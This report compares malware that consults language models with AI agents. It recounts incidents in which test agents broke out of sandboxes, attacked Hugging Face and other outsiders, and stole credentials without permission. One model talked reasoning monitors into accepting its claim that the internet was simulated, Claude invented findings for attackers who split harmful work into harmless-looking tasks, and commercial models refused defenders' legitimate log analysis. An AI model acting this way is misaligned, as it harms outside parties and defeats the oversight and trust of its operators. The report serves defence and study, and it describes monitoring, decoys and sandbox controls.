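Security products combine several methods to detect malware. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) describes Recipe Lister, a fake recipe program with a certificate that named a company as its publisher. The certificate made the file look legitimate to the first check, but further checks showed that the publisher was rare in the organisations concerned and that the file's contents appeared compressed or encrypted. Sandbox analysis then confirmed that the program was malicious. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw the file at more than 50 organisations and reports that the company's products blocked it every time.

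### The human operator

When an attack on a company's network changes course partway through, a person has usually decided on the change. The malware sends what it has found to an operator through command and control, and the operator decides whether to look for passwords, move to another machine or give up. FRUITSHELL, one of the tools in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), connects a compromised computer to the attacker's server and runs whatever commands arrive. The program is simple, but an attack that uses it can be as inventive as the person sending the commands.

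That person can attend to only a limited number of victims. In *The Closed Quorum*, a report from the security company Cisco Talos, Fetterman (2026) lists attention, working hours and mental effort as limits on human operators. Guan and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off. A skilled team can tailor an attack to one valuable target, but this takes a lot of time and work. A worm can spread to another machine with very little extra work, but only if the machine has a flaw that the worm's author prepared for.

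### Malware that consults a language model

Since 2025, some malware authors have tried to use a language model for part of this work while the malware is running, which differs from using AI to write the malware beforehand. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes LONGSTREAM, a program from suspected Russian operations against Ukraine. It contains a lot of model-written filler code, including 32 checks of whether the computer is on daylight saving time, probably to make the program look harmless. The filler is the same every time LONGSTREAM runs, and the program doesn't use a model during the attack.

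In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five malware families with new AI features. It classed two of them, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTLOCK, as experimental and had seen the other three in real operations. One of those three, FRUITSHELL, has an AI feature that is only hidden text meant to get it past AI-based security tools.

The malware PROMPTSTEAL is the best evidence that attackers have used a model this way against real victims. In June 2025, Google found the Russian government-backed group APT28 using it against Ukraine, the first time the company had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. It was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it sent fixed requests to a model on Hugging Face for commands that would collect details of the computer and copy documents from certain folders. It ran the commands without checking them and sent what it collected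 to the attackers.

The model wrote the commands, but APT28 had already decided what to steal and where to look. PROMPTSTEAL is closer to a workflow than to an agent. Google does not describe any step in which the model received the results and changed its approach. An ordinary program could have contained the same commands, so the main benefit of using a model may have been to keep them out of the file, where a scanner could find them. QUIETVAULT, which Google also saw in real operations, steals credentials for software development services, then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets.

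The PROMPTFLUX malware was designed to have Google's Gemini rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it, and one version requested a complete rewrite every hour. This is metamorphism with a language model in place of fixed rewriting rules. The self-updating function was switched off in samples Google examined, and the company judged that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a device or network.

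PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a program that contains instructions in ordinary language and has a model write the harmful code as it runs. The prototype examines the victim's system, produces its payload and writes a personalised ransom demand, all without human involvement. The researchers found that freely available models could do this on a variety of systems, adapting the code to each one. The model had much more freedom than in PROMPTSTEAL, but the researchers' instructions still set the goal of extortion.

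### Later cases

HONESTCUE, described in the February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, sends Gemini one fixed request for code that downloads and starts another piece of malware. Google notes that the request would not look malicious to someone who didn't know where it came from, which makes it hard for a model to refuse. Google suspects that one person or a small group was still testing the idea.

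The model has a more continuous role in PROMPTSPY, Android spyware that the security company ESET discovered. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a goal and a description of the screen, and the model returns the next tap or swipe. ESET found it using this ability to keep itself from being closed. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks its developers intended wider uses, because a separate part of the program supplies the goal. Conventional Android spyware relies heavily on a person to operate the phone remotely. PROMPTSPY reduces that work but still has an operator, who can restart it and change its settings through command and control.

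CLOSEDQUORUM, which Fetterman described in September 2026, has AI models vote on its next step instead of having an operator choose it. The malware queries up to four commercial models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google, and takes the action that most of them choose from a fixed set. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) lists several of the options, including stealing data, hiding code inside another program and keeping the malware on the computer. Another option, "move", had no working code in the sample that Talos examined. If the vote is tied, the malware follows DeepSeek's choice, and if no model answers, it waits and tries again.

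Talos worked out this process by reading the program's code. It never saw the program run from start to finish because the publicly distributed copy had no working keys for the AI services. Nobody has confirmed an attack with CLOSEDQUORUM, but Talos connected its developer to posts on criminal forums about payment card fraud, so the program probably isn't an academic exercise.

Relying on commercial AI models both helps and hinders an attacker. CLOSEDQUORUM needs no dedicated server that defenders could identify and block, and thousands of legitimate programs contact the same AI services. But a model may refuse a request or return an unusable answer, and the provider can close the attacker's account, as Google did with the accounts behind PROMPTFLUX. Talos recommends detecting such malware by its behaviour, since few legitimate programs both contact several AI services and read protected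 login data.

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues described a research worm that does not rely on commercial AI providers. It uses a model with published weights that is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable processor, it installs the model there, and copies of the worm on less powerful machines can also use it. The model examines each target, devises an attack and revises the attack if it fails.

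The researchers ran 15 week-long trials on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines, or 70%, and copied itself to 20.4. (The paper gives the first share as 73.8% because it divides by the 31.3 vulnerabilities the worm identified instead of the number of machines.) The worm also read published security notices during the attack and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training data ended. Earlier worms could use a new vulnerability only after a person added an exploit for it.

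The researchers made the test network an easy target by putting known weaknesses on its machines, and they did not try to hide the worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the trials as better evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden. It adds that defenders can still block the worm's routes by fixing flaws, isolating infected machines and dividing up the network. The model depended on its harness, which split the attack into phases and supplied technical knowledge that a small model lacks.

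| Malware | What the model decides | What people fixed beforehand | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | The exact commands | What to collect, and from where | Used against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | How to search for more secrets | The aim, and where to send what it finds | Seen in real operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | How to rewrite the program | Its purpose and ways of spreading | Experimental |
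| PromptLock | The harmful code and the ransom demand | The instructions and the aim | Research prototype |
| HONESTCUE | The code for one stage | The request and the rest of the attack | Probably a trial version |
| PROMPTSPY | The next tap or swipe | The rules for replying; the goal is supplied separately | Google names no victims |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Which listed action comes next | The list, the code for each action and the voting rules | None confirmed |
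| Guan and colleagues' worm | Which weaknesses to exploit, and how | The aim of spreading, the phases and the tools | Laboratory only |

Unit 42 tried to measure how much AI-related malware reaches victims. It collected 405 samples, counting even ordinary malware with an AI company's name on it, and found only 12 of them on its customers' computers. Seven were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that a model probably helped to write. Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as using a model while running, and its ordinary detection methods caught them all.

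These results provide little evidence about the newer programs, because the data from customers' computers ends in June 2025, the month Google identified PROMPTSTEAL. Unit 42 also searched for exact copies of known files, so it could have missed malware that rewrites itself. Its parent company sells the products that Unit 42 found effective. Unit 42's conclusion that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes" is true of FunkSec, but PROMPTSTEAL has no commands to run until a model supplies them.

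## How an agent's attack differs from malware

A worm and an agent can exploit the same flaw and do the same damage, but the worm follows instructions written beforehand, while the agent chooses each step based on the result of the last. Malware runs on the victim's computer. The model behind an agent usually runs in a data centre and acts on that computer over a network, much as a human intruder does, so cleaning the computer does not remove the agent.

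| | Conventional malware | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where the plan comes from | The author writes it before release | The model works it out during the attack, starting from a goal |
| Response to an error | Tries the next prepared option or stops | Reads the error and changes its approach |
| Choice of target | Whatever meets the author's conditions | May pick a target that nobody named |
| Use of new flaws | Only those the author prepared for | May find one during the attack |
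| Code left behind | Usually a copy of the program | Often tools written for one attack, plus accounts and stolen credentials |
| Speed | Can reach thousands of machines in hours or days | Hours or days for one network |
| Cost | Expensive to write, almost free to copy | Somebody pays for every attempt |
| Repeatability | Much the same each time, in the same conditions | Varies from run to run |
| Ability to stop on judgement | None; it stops when a condition in its code is met | Can decide to stop, but seldom does |

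### Plans and targets

During Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 published a harmful package by taking steps that no one had chosen for it, unlike Robert Morris's worm, which tried three routes that Morris had chosen before releasing it.

An agent may also choose its own target. OpenAI's agents worked out on their own that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks. But an agent that reasons badly can be less selective than carefully written malware. Stuxnet left nearly every computer it infected unharmed, while Opus 4.7 attacked a real company mainly because its name nearly matched that of a fictional one.

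### Why it matters to respond to errors

Suppose an attack needs five steps in a row and each try at a step succeeds half the time. With one try per step, the whole attack succeeds with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. If the attacker can try each step up to four times, and the tries are independent, a step fails only if all four tries fail, which has a probability of (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. The whole attack then succeeds with probability (15/16)⁵, or about 72%.

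Most of this gain comes from retrying the failed step instead of starting again. Four complete attempts from the first step would give only about a 12% chance of success, and it would take about 40 to reach 72%. An agent that keeps the access it has already gained needs at most 20 tries at individual steps for the same 72% chance.

Conventional malware makes up for its low odds of success on any one machine by attacking many. A worm that succeeded against only 3% of the 60,000 computers on the internet in 1988 would still have infected 1,800 of them. The ability to recover from errors therefore matters most to an attacker who wants to get into one particular network.

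In practice, tries are not independent, because if the target doesn't have the flaw, every try will fail. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the longer tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the five steps followed the same pattern, with an even chance on the mixed ones, a single try at a step would still succeed half the time on average. But four tries would raise the chance of passing each step only to about 65%, and the whole attack would succeed about 11% of the time, compared with 3% with one try per step and 72% if the four tries were independent.

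An agent doesn't have to repeat a method that fails. It may use an error message to work out what to change, or it may give up on a step and look for a way around it. Most of its attempts can still fail. According to Intelliway, failed paths vastly outnumbered successful ones in the attack on Hugging Face.

### New flaws and old ones

Malware can carry an exploit for a zero-day, but somebody has to find the flaw and write the exploit first. OpenAI's agents found zero-days in Artifactory while taking a test, and after the company blocked one route, they found another.

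Agents can also adapt an existing exploit, which requires less discovery but may be useful more often. OpenAI reports that on 19 July its agents retrieved a published exploit for a known Linux flaw and adapted it to the machine they were attacking. The Morris worm could not adapt its exploit to Sun computers.

Most of the summer's testing incidents required neither skill. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) notes that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

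### What the attack leaves behind

When malware infects a machine, analysts can often recover a copy and use it to search for the same program elsewhere. An agent may leave less to search for. Intelliway reports that the agents attacking Hugging Face rebuilt their tools from scratch in each new sandbox and left nothing on disk to preserve their access. In OpenAI's own network, agents had stolen a key that let them create new administrator credentials at will, so they did not need a hidden program to keep their access.

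The agents did leave other traces. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages.

An agent can also write malware, such as the command-and-control program that OpenAI's agents installed on Hugging Face's workers. An analyst who recovered that program could learn its capabilities but not what the agents planned to do next, because the file didn't contain their plan. Threat analysts quoted in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) say human attackers with AI tools are increasingly building new software for each attack. This makes it harder to group malware into families or to identify attackers by their tools.

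### Speed and cost

Agents attack faster than people but more slowly than worms. Hugging Face described the attack on its servers as operating "at machine speed", but an agent has to wait for its model to process the last result and generate the next action. A worm with a working exploit can use it on the next machine almost immediately. WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days, while about 700 OpenAI agents spent roughly two and a half days inside one company.

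Agents seem fast compared with a human team. OpenAI's agents went from running code on one worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an agent took 90 minutes to find and exploit a flaw, according to a security conference talk by an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, reported by Johnson. The attacker had named the target and asked for a way in, without saying which services to examine or how.

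A worm costs almost nothing to copy once it has been developed, whereas an agent's operator pays for computing on every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range cost $168, so attacking a thousand similar networks would cost about $168,000, and some of those attacks would fail. That is expensive compared with spreading a worm but very cheap compared with hiring a skilled team, which is why Hugging Face thinks such tools lower the cost of a "broad, patient, multi-stage campaign".

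### Repeatability and stopping

An analyst who reruns a malware sample will usually see the same behaviour. A defence that stops one copy also tends to stop the others. For example, registering a single web address stopped new copies of WannaCry on any machine that could reach the address. An agent, by contrast, may take a different route each time, or fail where it succeeded before. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts under the same conditions.

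An agent's behaviour also depends heavily on the software and instructions around the model. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its ExploitGym task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of OpenAI's public products. This result is preliminary and comes from the company's own experiment, and the reduction seems not to have been that large in every case. Even so, it means that a count of attacks in one setting is a poor guide to how the same model will behave in another. A worm's author would have to rewrite it to get a comparable change.

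Malware can stop only when a condition in its code is met, whatever machine it has reached, but an agent can stop because it has understood something that nobody prepared it for. Anthropic's research model stopped when it recognised a real company's name. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the evidence from METR's investigation, counts at least 20 transcripts in which an agent considered whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating.

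Agents often raised the question without acting on it. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack, but hundreds took part, and when Anthropic replayed its research model's run, the model seldom backed off promptly. Agents can evidently use their own judgement to stop, but relying on this as a safeguard would have failed in most of the documented cases.

### Compared with a human intruder

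Most entries in the table's last column also apply to skilled human intruders, who plan as they go, learn from errors, find new flaws and leave stolen credentials in use. An agent differs most from a program running alone, and less from a person who uses malware as one of several tools.

OpenAI partly accepts this. In its technical report, it writes that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and that familiar protections, such as strong authentication and giving each user only the access they need, remain vital. Intelliway also finds that none of the techniques used against Hugging Face were new. The agents exploited previously unreported flaws, but these belonged to well-known classes.

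In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) goes further and calls the incident a failure of security operations rather than a result about AI capability. OpenAI had isolated its agents from one another but gave them all access to a shared service with a network connection. Horatau argues that engineers have known for more than 30 years to expect a sandbox to fail and to limit the damage when it does.

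The attack required both poor isolation and capable agents. The sandbox's poor isolation created an opening, but an ordinary program in the same sandbox would have gone on fetching software packages through Artifactory. The agents looked for a weakness in Artifactory, found several, and then broke into a second company, whose systems OpenAI had not designed.

OpenAI considers agents new because they remove limits on attacks. It advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, proceeds linearly or is limited by one person's attention. The message board supports this view, because it let hundreds of agents use a credential soon after one of them found it. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) says the agents pursued goals that none could have achieved alone. That is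 plausible, but nobody has published a test of how far a single agent would have got with the same total budget.

Agents also have weaknesses that ordinary malware lacks. They need access to a model and enough computing power to run it, and a provider can cut off a customer it catches misusing the model. A conventional program can get the date wrong, but an agent can also reason from the date to a false explanation of its surroundings. Mythos 5, for example, took the year 2026 as a sign that the internet was staged.

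Malware that consults a model while running falls between conventional malware and an agent. ISACA, an association of IT governance and security professionals, considers it a significant step towards more autonomous malware, but some of these programs, such as PROMPTSTEAL, are still closer to conventional malware. Whether the model receives the results and can change the plan is a more useful distinction than whether the program contains AI.

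### Harm without a malicious author

NIST's definition of malware depends on intent, and nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI intended to attack an outsider. Their staff wanted to test a model. The model chose harmful ways to reach the goal they had given it, and a network connection let its actions affect real people.

Hugging Face could not tell this from the evidence on its own servers. In its first notice, it described an attacker "bound by no usage policy" and considered two explanations: a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated, or a freely available model without restrictions. Either way, the company assumed that a person wanted the attack to happen. Investigators normally infer an attacker's aims from what the attack does, and here the agents' actions looked like deliberate theft.

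The agents acted without malice, but transcripts that METR searched showed that they often knew they had no permission to touch Hugging Face. Fortune had reported in July, before that search, that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking".

Schneier asked how the case differed from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab", and why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the US law against computer fraud. One difference is that Morris himself wrote each of his worm's methods of breaking in and released it onto other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's staff did not write the attack on Hugging Face and learned of it only a week after it ended. A reader of Schneier's blog replied that prosecutors had been able to prove intent in Morris's case, while OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. These comments don't settle the legal question, but they show that the case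 fits poorly under rules that require intent to break in.

### Why these agents are not worms

Unlike a worm, the agents in the testing incidents did not copy themselves. The hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face were launched by OpenAI to take a test. Their activity spread because they shared notes, credentials and tools, and because new agents joined when they found the message board.

Copying the agent itself would mean copying the model's weights to another computer and running them there. The largest models need far more specialised hardware than a typical compromised server has. None of the published accounts describes an agent doing this. Hugging Face reported "self-migrating" command and control, but the term refers to the channel for sending instructions, which moved between public services. Agents installed the program on the 41 workers one after another, so it did not spread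 by itself either.

The agents therefore depend on the company that runs the model. If the company stops the model, the agents stop too, whatever access they have gained, although the accounts and programs they left behind may keep working. A worm keeps running without its author, as Morris discovered when he could not stop his.

An agent's ability to adapt and a worm's ability to copy itself are separate properties, but a developer can combine them, as Guan and colleagues did in a research worm that they designed to spread.

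### Attackers who use agents deliberately

Ten months before the attack on Hugging Face, people were already deliberately using agents to break into companies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one such operation, which the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

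Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important transitions, including the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. Between those decisions, Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tested credentials and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. It also kept notes detailed enough for another operator to take over.

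In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes. Even if all 30 targets had needed both stages and the longest review times, one person could have done the reviews in about 15 hours. Human attention still limited the operation, but much less than it limits conventional operators.

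The operators had to deceive the model about their harmful goal, which no malware author has to do. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless alone. In the testing incidents, by contrast, people gave models a legitimate goal, and the models attacked outsiders without being told to.

Claude also made mistakes that the attackers had to catch. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to hold credentials that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. Unlike a conventional password-guessing program, a model can report a login that never happened. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it was judging the models of 2025, and the attacker in Argentina a year later seems to have supervised much less.

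The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools and developed little malware of its own. It put its engineering effort into software that connected Claude to those tools and kept track of the attack. The agent mainly replaced the people who would otherwise have operated the tools.

The evidence is limited because Anthropic could observe only what happened through its own product, did not name the victims and made the 80–90% estimate itself. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* described the July case as a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. The espionage campaign had already moved far in that direction, but people still had to approve the next stage, while the July attack proceeded without such approval.

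### Faster and cheaper, with familiar methods

In September 2026, Martin reported that nobody had observed a rise in cyberattacks to match the record number of software fixes. But two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that it had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attacks hit several sectors, with effects ranging from outages to compromised systems.

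The attackers used what the NCSC calls "agentic offensive frameworks", harnesses that developers had built for authorised security testing. They ran these harnesses with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency considered a framework called Artex the most prominent. Artex was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

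The NCSC found that these harnesses work faster than people without them, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and their tools gave an attacker nothing beyond what a typical attacker could already get. The agency says organisations could have prevented nearly everything it has seen by following good security practice.

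This agrees closely with the retry calculation. An attacker doesn't need a new technique if a cheap agent can keep trying old ones until it finds a system that nobody has fixed. Retrying can also defeat a model's safeguards. CrowdStrike's analyst told the conference that when an older open model refuses a request, an attacker can start a new session and ask again. The company is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents.

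The NCSC's finding may apply more to careless attackers than careful ones. The agency describes the attacks as noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now. Organisations are more likely to notice and report noisy attacks, so the reports could leave out quieter ones, including any that used a new flaw.

The attackers it describes were also using cheap models rather than the best ones. On 1 December, after both Astra models had solved Zero Energy, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk and expose fewer systems to the internet. Its November finding that the methods were familiar was about attacks organisations had reported that autumn. Models that anyone can download have been only months behind the leading ones.

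## How the agents were detected and stopped, and how testing changed

The NCSC describes current AI-assisted attacks as noisy, meaning they are easier to detect, but detection helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI received its first alert about its agents more than three weeks before it connected them with the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic learned of its incidents from old transcripts, in some cases months after they happened.

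| Who found the activity | What exposed it | How long after it began | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own AI-assisted monitoring | About two and a half days after agents first read data from its servers | Staff cut off the agents' access |
| OpenAI | An alert on 19 July about unusual account activity | 11 days after agents regained internet access | Staff stopped the tests |
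| Anthropic | A review of old transcripts | Up to nearly four months, or about seven for the fourth incident | The runs had already ended |
| AISI | Unusual outgoing traffic | Up to three days | Staff ended all the runs |

### Alerts that nobody connected

OpenAI's tools issued alerts on 27 June and 5 July. After the first alert, the on-call team let the test continue. After the second, staff rebuilt Artifactory and closed the route the agents had used. But when testing resumed on 7 July, persistent models had the same hard tasks and the same shared service, and agents regained internet access just after midnight.

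On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later, at 12:03, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 secrets in OpenAI's research network and took over Artifactory's host machine.

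As Willison points out, OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the attack only when it asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that the research model's whole family was shut down, but it found and stopped another version on 29 July.

Hugging Face had caught the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its monitoring system uses a language model to separate real warnings from everyday noise, and Hugging Face says that connecting several warnings exposed the attack. The attack could have been detected sooner. According to noze, several security tools produced warnings while the agents were active, but the warnings were not given high enough priority for anyone to connect them. Rob T. Lee of SANS, a security training organisation, adds that the early reconnaissance produced weak signals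 that each fell below the threshold for investigation. Much of the attack also took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day.

Anthropic did not detect the incidents when they happened. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but says it generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. When it started looking for incidents in July, it found the first three within a day and the fourth in August.

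The two affected companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing, so testers can't rely on victims to report a test that has gone wrong. PyPI's automated checks, however, caught Mythos 5's harmful package.

On 28 July, AISI's general network monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, which hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using it to get around restrictions on GitHub. AISI began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. An agent whose traffic attracted less attention might have continued for longer, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself. The project's maintainer was the one who refused the harmful code.

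### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face needed to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, many of them encrypted or incoherent. It first gave the log to leading commercial AI models, which refused much of the work. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. An investigator has to show a model real attack commands and harmful code, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish this from an attacker asking for help.

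Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran the model on its own machines so that the stolen credentials in the log would not leave the company, and says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. According to noze, a simple search of the log had found only a quarter of the secrets the agents took, because the agents had disguised their data. Investigators found the rest after they worked out the encoding.

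David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, used the case to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models perform. He wrote in a post that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face, whose business is built around open models, said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack.

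The refusals obstructed the investigation, but Hugging Face does not say that they prolonged the intrusion. If a provider dropped its safeguards for anyone who claimed to be investigating an attack, attackers could make the same claim to get around them. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had used a similar claim with Claude, saying the group worked for legitimate security firms.

Providers can give verified defenders wider access, as Anthropic does, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for it. Lee, at SANS, says the fallback should be a tested model, not an exception process. A post-mortem he co-wrote on the attack gives the same advice.

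### Looking for behaviour instead of known code

Signatures of known code do little to detect agents that keep rebuilding their tools and often use valid credentials instead of malware. The agents at Hugging Face also sent instructions through more than a hundred single-use addresses on well-known public services. As noze notes, filters that block disreputable websites would not have stopped this traffic.

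Elastic, a security software company, recommends watching for results that an attacker needs regardless of its tools. Warning signs include a data-processing program that unexpectedly opens a command line, a program that gathers credentials, and a credential that appears somewhere unfamiliar. Elastic matched its existing detection rules to the published stages of the attack and replayed the attack with mock data. This work makes the approach plausible but does not prove that the rules would have caught the agents in time.

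The agents also behaved in ways that a careful human intruder would not. They repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilled steps with malformed commands, and left encryption keys behind. Some of their searches mentioned the benchmark. Elastic advises using these habits only as supporting evidence, not as grounds for blocking a program, since each can have an innocent cause. More capable agents may also stop showing these habits.

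Decoys may stay effective for longer. Lee recommends planting fake credentials and systems, because agents have trouble distinguishing them from real ones and legitimate users have no reason to touch them. A single use of a decoy can therefore justify an immediate response, whereas Hugging Face's staff had to piece together weak signals. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires to its research network.

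Ordinary precautions would also have limited the damage. noze attributes much of the agents' progress inside Hugging Face to three common mistakes. A setup error gave a shared account far too many rights, a compromised program could read a key for signing identity tokens, and a valid key to the private network was accessible. Fixing these would have made the rest of the network harder to reach, though it would not have kept the agents off the first server. At OpenAI, giving each run its own credential and package service would have made it harder for agents to find one another.

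Existing barriers stopped some attempts. For example, Elastic reports that a list of permitted addresses blocked the agents' first attempts to get into the dataset workers, but the agents then found another way in.

Cleanup was also harder than usual. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its staff could not tell scattered benchmark code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence.

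### Would the public safeguards have worked?

In preliminary results, OpenAI found that the harness and instructions of its public products could cut attacks on outside systems more than a hundredfold, compared with the simple, general instructions it uses when testing research models.

The company doesn't give the underlying rates or the number of runs, and it names ChatGPT's harness in one passage and Codex's in another. The harness and the instructions changed together, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Instructions alone can have a large effect, though, as AISI found when it added one sentence about scope to GPT-6 Astra's exercises.

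A hundredfold reduction might still not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredth of that would be about seven. This is only a rough illustration, since the agents influenced one another. But even a few agents could matter, because a single agent found the exposed credentials that made it possible for the others to join.

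OpenAI also used records from the incident to test its auto-review system, in which another model checks risky actions before they happen. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Anthropic tested its safeguards against its own three main incidents. The cyber classifiers on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and the automatic checks in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two.

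Anthropic's new monitors for reading a model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that the internet was simulated. The monitors that check actions live caught the behaviour reliably. Both companies were testing against attacks they already knew about, which are easier to catch than new ones.

### New rules for tests

All three organisations have tightened internet access. OpenAI now bars high-risk tests from reaching the internet, either directly or through another system, and allows a cached service only where a test needs one. Anthropic requires outside testers who use its models with reduced safeguards to work without internet access by default, and to verify this before every test. AISI staff must now justify internet access each time.

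The rules for outside testers are especially important because one supplier can expose several developers at once. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's breach came from the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as earlier cases, CTV News reports.

Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in a virtual machine with two separate sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one around the wider cluster, so that one flaw should not defeat both. If three barriers each had a 10% chance of failing, and failed independently, all three would fail 0.1% of the time, but if the same flaw opened all three, the chance would be 10%. Artifactory was a shared weakness of this kind because it gave agents both a route to the internet and a place to exchange messages.

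Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model attack the sandbox before the real test begins. It says they should do this without internet access and under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell the model to stop and report if it gets out. The Trail of Bits escape test took a similar approach.

Testers are also trying to stop agents during a run instead of finding out afterward what they did. Anthropic's new classifier looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company uses a modified version in training so that models don't learn to evade it. AISI is building its own live monitoring.

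OpenAI had mainly monitored the reasoning of its staff's coding agents, and has since extended this monitoring to training and tests. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans so openly, but OpenAI improved the system with hindsight. In October 2026, METR reported that outside reviewers had still found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI replied that it now monitors every training run of its strongest models.

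OpenAI's new rules also change what happens after an alert, because an earlier alert would not have helped if staff had again let the test continue. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, they would have paused the tests by about 13:00 on 19 July, more than an hour and a half before the agents read OpenAI's secrets.

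OpenAI is also centralising its response to such incidents, with rules on who must be told, who can stop a test and who contacts affected outsiders. This should make leaders less likely to overlook what other staff have seen, as happened with the message board.

### Solvable tasks and written limits

Anthropic now requires outside testers to confirm that a task can be solved, and AISI is adding similar checks. Anthropic has some experimental evidence that training on faulty tasks makes models misbehave. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could cheat. In simulated exercises, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training did not misbehave as much, nor did several of the company's public models.

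Anthropic had already paused changes to its training environments for about a month in April to repair them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, but acknowledges that some faulty ones still got through. OpenAI plans to train its models more heavily not to exploit weaknesses in their tasks.

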